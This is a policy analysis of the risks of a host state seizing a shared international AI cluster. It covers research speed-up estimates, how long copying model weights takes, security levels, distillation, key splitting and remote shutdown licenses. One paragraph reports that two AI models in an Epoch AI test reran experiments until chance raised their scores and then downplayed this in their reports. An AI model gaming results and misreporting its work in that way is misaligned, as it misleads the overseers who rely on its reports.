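The best outside estimate of the speed-up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending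 on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

If its opponents had no AI help, a host working at 1.9 times the normal pace would gain a year's lead in about 13 months. At 1.4 times, it would need two and a half years. But the opponents would have AI help too, which would shrink or remove the lead. The host would probably also do worse than Anthropic, which has its own researchers and knows its own methods. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, a reasonable precaution to avoid helping other developers.

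A newer model can speed up work considerably on a suitable task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is closer to the situation after a seizure, when the host might have a newer model than some of its opponents. But making a script faster has an obvious measure of success, which a lot of research lacks.

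In October, according to OpenAI, agents working without human intervention finished 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

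*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, which gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out of their reports. Newer models that seemed to have learned the human method from their training data still failed to match it fully.

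So an unattended cluster would not have done good research in the autumn of 2026, and a host without experts might not have noticed. However, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although people still supervised and Claude supplied some of the ratings. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast. A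 host that seized a cluster in 2028 might get models that are much better at research.

### What counts as a decisive advantage

The 1946 consultants set a fairly low bar for advantage, which was enough bombs to influence a war. In AI, people more often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. More ordinary gains, such as a few months of better hacking tools, fall between the two. A host could use those to steal secrets or damage power grids, but not to disarm anyone.

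Those who expect a rapid, decisive lead think research will soon speed itself up. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that the world could go from basically normal to controlled by a superintelligence in a year or two. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did not agree to slow down. METR found nothing obvious that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. On this view, a head start of even a few weeks could be decisive, because the leader would improve faster every week while its rivals were still organizing. If research at a seized site ran at ten times the normal pace and opponents managed 1.9 times, the host would gain a year's lead in about six weeks.

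The arithmetic is sound, but the tenfold speed is an assumption, and skeptics mostly argue that bottlenecks will prevent it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and expects compute to become a tighter limit as other obstacles are removed. A seized site would also have a fixed number of chips while the rest of the world kept adding more. Even Colossus 2 has only about 2 to 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, if the total grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 during 2026.

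The Plan A forecasters estimate that a state that cheated on a treaty by hiding 1.5 percent of its chips, and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. For China, 1.5 percent would have been between 15,000 and 42,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is in the same range as JUPITER, so the estimate is reassuring about a small shared cluster, but much less so about a site with half a million chips.

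Followers could also erode the lead. Open-weight models trail by months, and Astral Codex Ten expects better chips and methods to eventually bring today's city-sized training runs within reach of university hardware. A host that kept its model private might hold its lead longer than companies that sell theirs to anyone, since rivals could not study the model's answers. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that limits on large clusters would stop mattering. Another estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on compute. If that estimate is roughly right, followers with more chips would usually catch up with a host that had better ideas.

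On present evidence, the skeptics are right about any single site outside the United States if Washington opposes the seizure. The host would have a small share of the world's compute, a model that cannot yet do research alone, and rivals who already have similar models. That conclusion would change if AI became able to run the whole research process before governments noticed, and the rapid rise in OpenAI's figures is a reason not to treat that possibility as remote.

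### Which uses leave time to respond

Past responses give a rough idea of how fast governments move. China blocked Nexperia's exports four days after the Dutch order. The United States joined Israel's bombing of Iran nine days after it began. The coalition against Iraq went to war more than five months after the invasion of Kuwait.

| What the host does | Time to a result | Can opponents respond in time? |
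| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes seized bomb metal, with everything else ready | 7 to 10 days | Only with measures prepared beforehand |
| Builds a first bomb from enriched uranium, unprepared | Three months to a year | Yes, if they detect it |
| Runs a model already on the site | Hours to days | No |
| Finishes a run that is 80 percent complete | 3 to 33 days | Perhaps, with larger clusters ready |
| Trains from scratch on 100,000 chips | About five and a half months | Yes |
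| Trains from scratch on a million chips | About 17 days | Only with larger clusters ready |
| Gains a year's lead through AI research, at the pace METR measured | 13 months or more | Yes |

The training rows assume a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The matching plants proposed in 1946 would help in the slower cases, where opponents can convert a site or start their own training run. They would not help against the immediate use of a finished model unless opponents had one about as good.

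The host also chooses when to seize the facility, and the best time would be just after a long training run, when the owners have paid for all the compute and the site holds a finished, unreleased model. Even with a modest cluster, the host would then gain an advantage within hours or days instead of months. The other owners could keep pace only if they already had the same weights elsewhere and enough chips to run them.

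## Copying model weights and research secrets

The 1946 assumption that nobody can copy the assets does not hold for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas taking uranium reduces the stockpile.

A host can get the model by copying its weights, without seizing anything. If four hosts each have 25 units of capacity, a host that breaks with its partners still has only 25 units of chips against their 75, but it has the whole model. If it also owns 100 units outside the project, all of them can now run the project's best model. A host that copies secretly also keeps what it would lose in a seizure, including the foreign engineers, the next delivery of chips and its partners' money.

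Secret copying also removes the warning that the consultants relied on, because the other members might learn nothing until the host's own AI suddenly improved. Partners may also keep wrongly suspecting a host that has copied nothing, because it cannot prove that it hasn't, and suspicion makes a first strike tempting.

Spreading sites among countries reduces the number of chips each host could gain, but it makes copying more likely. Suppose each host has a 10 percent chance of copying the weights over some period, and the hosts decide independently. The chance that at least one copies them is 10 percent with one site, 34 percent with four and 61 percent with nine. The 10 percent is invented, but the chance rises with the number of sites whatever the starting figure.

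### How long a copy takes

The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte at one byte each. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best closed models, so one to ten terabytes is only a working range. The time to send a file is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / link speed in bits per second

At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Ten terabytes take a little over two hours.

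Limiting how fast data can leave a network can make model weights much slower to copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from AI companies, proposes keeping the weights in an isolated part of the network with a hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues chose hardware because the limit would then hold even if other defenses failed and nobody noticed the attempt. They let each organization set the exact limit.

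| Speed of the outgoing link | 1 terabyte | 10 terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 25 years |

The link still has to carry the model's useful output, but text takes up little data. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that take up about four bytes each. A one-megabit link could therefore carry about 31,000 tokens a second, probably enough for a research team. A site that served a million people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that speed one terabyte could leave in under an hour and a half. So the limit suits a training or research site much better than one that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the limit works only if the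 model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

The limit also makes it harder to spread a project over several countries. Under the draft, each isolated area must be inside one facility, and anything too big for the link must travel on encrypted drives under physical protection. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across distant sites infeasible. Four countries with a quarter of the chips each might then be able to train four smaller models but not one large one.

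### How well laboratories protect their weights

Most discussions of weight security use a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024). Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to research secrets.

| Level | Attackers a system should stop |
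| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Two and a half years later, the leading companies seem to be around level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at level 3 or just under it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes the same report as putting them below level 3. The difference hardly matters for a host state, since level 3 isn't meant to stop any capable government. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk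 on protecting data centers and weights, gave a similar estimate, and thought most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker added that nobody states this publicly, so all of these figures are informed guesses.

Recent incidents are consistent with these guesses. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, though using a model is far short of copying its weights.

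Better protection takes time. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft standard, aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* confirms that current best practice does not reach it. An international project that hired one of these companies to build its models would presumably start with that company's security.

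### A host that controls the building

Even level 5 would not be designed to withstand a hostile host state. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, several years and skills well ahead of anything publicly known. That attacker still has to break in, while the host can send in police and hold the building for as long as it likes.

Some of the strongest protections also need help from a government. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether companies can vet their staff well enough without official involvement, and they note that the American government and its contractors can buy better network encryption than other companies can. The draft requires someone to respond to intrusion alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. At a shared facility, the host government would normally vet the staff and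 answer the alarms. It would learn more about how the site works as it did more to keep other countries' spies out.

Security can still force a host to act openly. If the outgoing link runs at 10 gigabits per second, the host might copy the weights in a quarter of an hour and deny it afterward. At one megabit per second, it would have to wait three months or send people into the protected rooms. The draft standard requires two cleared people to be present there at all times, and project members could insist that the two come from different countries. A foreign engineer who saw soldiers take the drives and managed to tell someone would give the other members roughly the signal that the consultants wanted. The host could still use the weights unless something else prevented it.

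### Secrets that people carry

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are kept in many places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Some of the most valuable secrets are so short that a limit on outgoing data would not stop them from leaking. Participants in their workshop pointed out that an idea as important as attention, the mechanism at the center of today's language models, could leak in an overheard phone call.

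The study draws on 20 experts and lists 44 ways secrets could get out. The experts rated the routes that depend on people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. The researchers produced these ratings by combining the experts' yes-or-no judgments, so the ratings rank the routes by concern but don't give probabilities.

A state that steals model weights can run the model at once, while a state that steals training methods gets no model but can use them in every later training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, methods 16 months ahead need a quarter of the compute, so a host with 250,000 H100-equivalents and a 16-month lead could train as well as a rival with a million.

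The gain from copied weights or secrets depends on what the recipient already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a weak state could sell it to a strong one. A leak would therefore help the United States or China far more than it would help a small host with one shared cluster.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed releasing American atomic secrets in stages, with a limited set for the first UN talks, more once the international Authority was ready to start work, and the details of weapons research possibly much later. It said that theory passed on by word of mouth might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps nothing significant, because the rival would still need a major program lasting many years. Leaked AI research is a greater concern because a country that already has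 a large cluster has done the slow part, and can try a better method in its next training run.

Secrecy would be even harder in an international project, because its staff would come from every member state. At the top level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage isolated buildings, on-site living quarters, travel limits and no remote work. Secrets would be divided into compartments, and nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive. These rules would be hard on any research staff, but here they would also have to cover people whose families, pensions and next jobs are in nine or ten countries, and whose governments may ask them what they know. Researchers who returned home would still know what they had learned.

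The members would have to decide whether they want to keep secrets from each other. If each compartment employs people from every member country, any government can piece together the research from its own citizens. If the compartments are divided by nationality, some members will pay for research they never see. Mixing nationalities is worse for secrecy but better for balance, because a host that seizes the site then learns little that the other members don't already know.

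### Learning from a model's answers

A state can also gain much of a model's ability without its weights or its makers' methods. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Distillation needs far less data than copying the weights. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, 1/250 the size of a one-terabyte model, and could be sent over a one-megabit-per-second link in about nine hours. A limit that strict would delay copying the weights by about three months but would barely slow distillation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list a model's outputs, along with its weights, among the assets that need protection.

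In *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission since at least late 2024. The American agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies call the technique itself legitimate and useful, but object to the scale, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the American companies' terms. They advise American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

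The advisory lists many models but gives little evidence that outsiders can check, and one of its lists looks wrong. It says that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models or may contain a mistake. Distillation is also hard to separate from the companies' own ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success with much less compute at least partly to better algorithms, and count distillation among them.

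Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

In a shared project, any member with generous access to the model could distill it, whether or not it hosted a site. Restricting access would protect the project's lead but take away much of what the members had paid for. Distillation does less damage than copying the weights, because the distiller needs its own cluster to train on the model's answers and usually ends up with a weaker model. It may also be welcome, because a host that seizes the original gains less if every member has distilled it.

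### Splitting the key

One remedy is to encrypt the weights so that no single government can open them. Forethought suggests that the founding members of an international project each hold a part, with two-thirds of them needed to unlock the model. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names Shamir's Secret Sharing as a possible method.

The method hides a number in a curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The organizer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the first member the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, which meets the vertical axis at 7. A member with only one point can draw a line through it to any number on the axis, so he learns nothing useful. To require six members, the organizer uses a curve with powers of x up to the fifth. Real systems do the arithmetic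 with remainders, so that one point gives no hint of the secret. The secret here would be the short key that decrypts the weights.

With nine founding members, six would have to agree to decrypt the model weights, so any four could block it. A host that seized the encrypted file would have a few terabytes of data it could not read. If every member also kept a copy of the file at home, six of the other eight could combine their parts of the key, decrypt it and run the model. This would be better than the 1946 balance, in which the host and its opponents would all have had working plants.

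If four members lost their parts or left the project on bad terms, nobody could open the file again. The lock also conflicts with the voting rules. Forethought gives the United States 52 percent of the votes and requires two-thirds for a decision to release weights, so the United States could block a release by vote. But six other founding members could open the file without it, and the United States might object to that. The proliferation risk is low as long as the file stays shut. Once six governments have opened it, there may be six or more usable copies.

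A larger gap is that the lock protects the weights only while nobody is running the model, because a chip has to decrypt them to use them. The members could issue a key for one job at a time, but a host that seized the site during a job would find a working model there.

### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Hardware might close that gap. The weights would stay encrypted until they were inside the chip, and the chip would encrypt anything it sent out. Each chip would carry a secret identity from the factory, which it could use to prove to the owners abroad what it was and which software it was running. The owners would send the decryption key only if the proof was valid. If someone tampered with the chip, it could erase its secrets.

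Today's chips provide some of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of it, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attack. That may be enough for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator, but a host state can take a chip to a government laboratory and keep it there for a year. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for stronger hardware to protect weights where today's protected chips are not enough, and counts security against top-tier attackers among the field's hardest problems. Such features take years to develop, so a project that wants them in 2030 would need to be talking to chip designers now.

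If the hardware worked, a host that seized the site would have chips and an unreadable file, and the count of 25 units against 75 would again describe its position, as it does with uranium. The method creates no extra copies, so it does not add to proliferation. But it protects some members better than others. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can get around every other safeguard. American companies design most of the leading chips, so Germany or Japan would have to trust that Washington had not pressured those companies to alter them. The hardware would therefore work better against a seizure by Germany than against one by the United States, which is the seizure that Forethought's lock is meant to prevent.

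### A copy for every member

The members could also each hold a working copy of the weights. A host that seized its site would then gain no model it didn't already have, and the others would not have to open a locked file during a crisis. The consultants planned something similar for atomic knowledge.

Giving every member a copy of the weights would still leave them with unequal capabilities. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and could run millions of instances of the model while most members ran a few. A host could also run its copy on chips outside the project, without seizing anything. Sharing the weights would therefore remove a small host's incentive to seize a facility, but it would not reduce the advantage of countries with more computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal methods used to create them,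 so sharing them would also give away some of the research secrets.

Copying carries the highest proliferation risk of the three remedies. Nine governments would each have to protect a copy, and a thief would need to steal only the least protected one. *AI Security Priorities* warns that anyone with the weights could strip out a model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The owners could not recall it. Even a member that later left the project on bad terms would keep its copy.

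Sharing models after a delay would reduce the harm from theft, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If the project shared each model about seven months after a rival company released an equally good one, thieves would gain little that they could not soon download. But if a host seized the newest model in the week its training ended, the older copies already shared would do little to offset the host's advantage.

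## Running a seized cluster without outside support

A host that seizes a cluster has to keep it running. Few countries make advanced AI chips, and few have engineers who have run tens of thousands of them as one machine, so the owners could respond to a seizure by withholding parts and engineers. They could do this without matching clusters in other countries, but if they had them, those clusters could keep growing while the seized one wore out.

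### What the host can supply itself

Power gives the owners the least leverage, because the host already supplies it and can divert electricity from factories and homes. Egan notes that some of the nondemocratic countries trying to build frontier-scale data centers have ready access to energy. A host that burns imported fuel is more vulnerable, and backup generators would help only briefly. A 100-megawatt site running on diesel would burn roughly 650,000 liters a day, more than 20 truckloads.

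Network and cooling parts seem to last fairly well. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) classified 678 unexpected interruptions to training on about 32,000 of Meta's chips. Network switches and cables caused 36 of them, and cooling caused two. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, and 0.051 percent of the switches have a critical error or crash. Both rates are under 1 percent a year. Many countries make pumps and fans, and a host could take spare switches from parts of the cluster that no longer had working chips.

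Existing software keeps working without its maker, so a host could probably run a mature cluster on frozen software for years, though with a growing risk of hacking. Updates matter more when something is new or broken. Salpekar and colleagues found that a bug in the built-in software (firmware) of some disk drives was blocking all writes to them. Normally only the manufacturer can fix such a bug. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup Inc., 2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips whose operators struggled at first because common AI software did not fully support such a new chip. A host that seized a cluster in its first months of operation would inherit problems like these.

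The loss of staff would cause problems soonest, because faults can be hard to diagnose. At Meta, 37 of the interruptions involved faulty arithmetic, which can corrupt a model without stopping the machine. Engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, the error affected 32 consecutive numbers in a model of 2 trillion. At the cluster that Lablup describes, five organizations, including Nvidia's Korean branch, had to share their monitoring data before they could diagnose a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers worked together.

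Automation reduces the need for outside support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training job in which software cleared 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. According to *SIGMA* (2025), the longest run on a cluster of newly released chips rose from 24 hours in March to 80 in July as engineers added automatic repair. A host state would benefit from these tools only if the owners left them on the site and the host's staff could maintain them.

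Larger training jobs lose more of their time to failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes and that an ordinary restart takes up to 10 minutes, so the chips do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Their software keeps most of the cluster working while one part restarts, which raises the figure to 80 percent. A host that lost such software would lose almost half of the cluster's output. The host could split the chips among smaller jobs, since Meta's runs on 32,000 chips were productive at least 95 percent of the time, but then it could not train one very large model as quickly.

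Running a finished model takes much less expertise. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a 128-chip cluster entirely from second-hand parts and used it to serve language models for a year without vendor support. Of the 58 incidents they had, 50 needed only a reset or restart, and the other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one AI chip. Cao and colleagues think the approach suits inference much better than training, which needs faster links between chips and weeks of unbroken operation.

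### How often chips fail

Replacement chips are the hardest thing for a host to supply, so the failure rate limits how long the cluster lasts. Operators have published very different rates, partly because some count every interruption and others count only broken parts.

A reasonable starting estimate is that the cluster loses 9 percent of its chips a year. This rate is based on Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, when faulty chips and chip memory interrupted work 220 times in 54 days. Epoch AI counts 268 such failures in the same run, which would be 11 percent a year, but notes that a failure did not necessarily destroy the chip.

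The newer Meta data suggest a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and the chips and their memory caused 32 percent of them. With the usual eight chips per server, about 3 percent of chips would cause an interruption each year. But a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips implies a much higher rate. If the mix of causes were the same, the annual rate for chips would be back at 9 percent. The paper does not reconcile the two figures.

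Other evidence falls on both sides of this range. Cao and colleagues had to replace one of their 128 chips, or less than 1 percent, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. They had also tested the chips and removed weak ones beforehand. In a blog post on how long AI chips last, Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server using Nvidia's A100, a chip first made in 2020. *ReviveMoE* (2026), however, cites IBM's experience of 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failing every month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Without any repairs, IBM would have had between 54 and 78 percent of its hardware left after a year.

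Many failures need no new parts. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 chips, and the standard remedy for faults that the chips reported was to reset the chip, reboot the server or restart the program. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators left a machine out of a job. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on 1,168 chips at the University of Illinois. Servers there were available 99.5 percent of the time, but one fault that needed only a reboot kept a server out of use for 23 hours.

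Hosts can also repair chips. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), about a dozen small Chinese companies fix Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell or service there. One can repair up to 500 a month and another up to 200, usually for $1,400 to $2,800 each. Together the two could repair up to 8,400 a year, slightly fewer than the 9,000 repairs needed by a cluster of 100,000 chips in which 9 percent fail each year. Nvidia calls using restricted chips without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the demand for repairs suggests that some users find it worthwhile. Most countries do not have such an industry, though a host could start one or send its chips to China.

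Repair skills matter because one failed chip can idle the working chips in the same server. If 9 percent of chips fail at random in a year, a host whose technicians can move working chips between servers keeps 91 percent of the cluster. If they can't, only 47 percent of eight-chip servers will still have all eight working (0.91 to the eighth power). Some jobs can run on an incomplete server, which would reduce the loss, but a host with poor technicians could still lose several times the capacity of the failed chips.

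### How fast a cut-off cluster falls behind

Suppose the host gets no new chips and loses a fraction *f* of its cluster each year, while its rivals' computing power grows *g* times a year. After *t* years, the cluster's strength relative to its rivals, compared with the day of the seizure, is

((1 − f) / g)^t

If the host loses 9 percent of its chips a year, it has 91 percent of them after one year and 83 percent after two. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2019 to early 2025. If rivals grow at that rate, the cluster's strength relative to them falls to 40 percent after one year and 16 percent after two. Even if no chip failed, it would fall to 43 and 19 percent. The rivals' growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the decline, measured on a logarithmic scale.

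Newer figures change the result only slightly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and total capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The table combines these rates with the lower failure rate from Meta and IBM's highest one. It also shows the result if growth slowed to a factor of 1.25 a year, the rate Europe 2031 projects for 2031.

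| Chips lost a year | Yearly growth of rivals' compute | Relative strength after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | None | 91% | 83% |
| None | 2.3 times | 43% | 19% |
| 9% | 2.3 times | 40% | 16% |
| 3% | 2.6 times | 37% | 14% |
| 3% | 3 times | 32% | 10% |
| 46% | 2.6 times | 21% | 4% |
| 3% | 1.25 times | 78% | 60% |

A seized cluster may lose value even faster if it is used to run AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6 times in a year, because newer chips improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

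Refusing to sell the host new chips is therefore a stronger measure than refusing to send it spare parts. A host might find another supplier, as Egypt found Soviet pilots for the Suez Canal, but Huawei has few chips to spare.

The calculation also assumes that the rivals can keep buying chips. If the United States seized a cluster, it could cut off the other owners' supply of American-designed chips, and their clusters would decay instead of the seized one. But Forethought suggests that countries essential to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that print them. Factories that already have those machines would keep running for some time, however, so a boycott would affect the United States later than the loss of Nvidia's chips would affect a small host.

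### Shutting the cluster down from abroad

The owners might be able to disable a seized cluster before it deteriorates. An administrator in another country can already shut down servers over an ordinary network connection, but a host that controls the building can block the command by unplugging the cable.

An expiring license could disable a seized cluster even if the host cut its outside connection. Each chip would store a key for checking the owners' digital signature and would count its own running time. Every few weeks, the owners would sign a message allowing each chip a certain amount of further work. A chip that received no message would stop or slow down when its allowance ran out. The host could not forge a signature, but it might alter the chips in a laboratory. Today's protected chips can already prove their identity to a distant owner, which is one component of such a system.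 Licenses that could stop a whole training cluster are still a proposal.

The length of the license limits how much computing the host can do after a seizure. With 30-day licenses, a host that seized the cluster just after a renewal would have 30 days, almost enough for 100,000 H100s to finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations that was already 80 percent complete. Daily licenses would leave the host a day at most, but a one-day failure of the renewal system would stop the entire site. With one such failure a year, the site would lose about 0.3 percent of its annual computing time, less than the 0.5 percent the Illinois servers lost to ordinary faults.

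A working shutdown shifts the balance of capacity toward the other hosts. If four hosts have 25 shared units each and one seizes its site, it would have nothing against 75, instead of 25 against 75. Two allied hosts that seized their sites would have nothing against 50, instead of 50 against 50. But a shutdown does not affect chips that the host already owned. The United States already has so many that losing its half of a shared project would make little difference.

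Location checks can expose smuggling, but a seized cluster normally stays at its registered address and would pass every check. In a common design, a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known location, and the response time limits how far away the chip could be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. After a seizure, the check would help only if the host moved the chips a long way, perhaps to protect them from bombing.

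### Who holds the switch

Forethought's plan to give all nine founding members a switch does not specify whether one member could use it alone. Requiring more members to agree would make a wrongful shutdown less likely, but would make it more likely that a needed shutdown fails to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that members decide independently, that each has a 5 percent chance a year of wanting to shut the project down without good reason, and that after a seizure each of the other eight has an 80 percent chance of being willing to act.

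| Members needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown after a seizure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 37% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| Six | Almost 0% | 80% |

Requiring three members looks best with these figures, although allies might act together. Letting any one member act alone is also dangerous, because the host that seizes a site has a switch too. It could turn off its partners' clusters before they turned off its own, and if it had found a way around the lock on its own chips, it would have the only working cluster in the project. A safer rule would require several signatures and automatically exclude the member accused of the seizure, but the members would then need to agree on what counts as a seizure.

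Forethought doubts that the United States would accept a foreign-controlled switch for disabling chips. In the version with footnotes, it credits Lukas Finnveden with an alternative in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time, but cannot remotely disable its partners' chips. Suppose that the United States owned 52 of 100 units, matching its share of votes, that half of all the units were on American soil, and that every site had the same mix of owners. After an American seizure, the partners would destroy their 24 units in the United States, and Washington would probably destroy its 26 units abroad. That would leave the United States with 26 units and its partners with 24, about the same ratio as before, but half the project would be gone. A seizure would therefore do great damage, but so would a false alarm, because the destroyed chips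 could not be recovered.

### American law

No American statute yet requires a location check or a shutdown control on AI chips. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills lawmakers were considering for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The final text was due in December.

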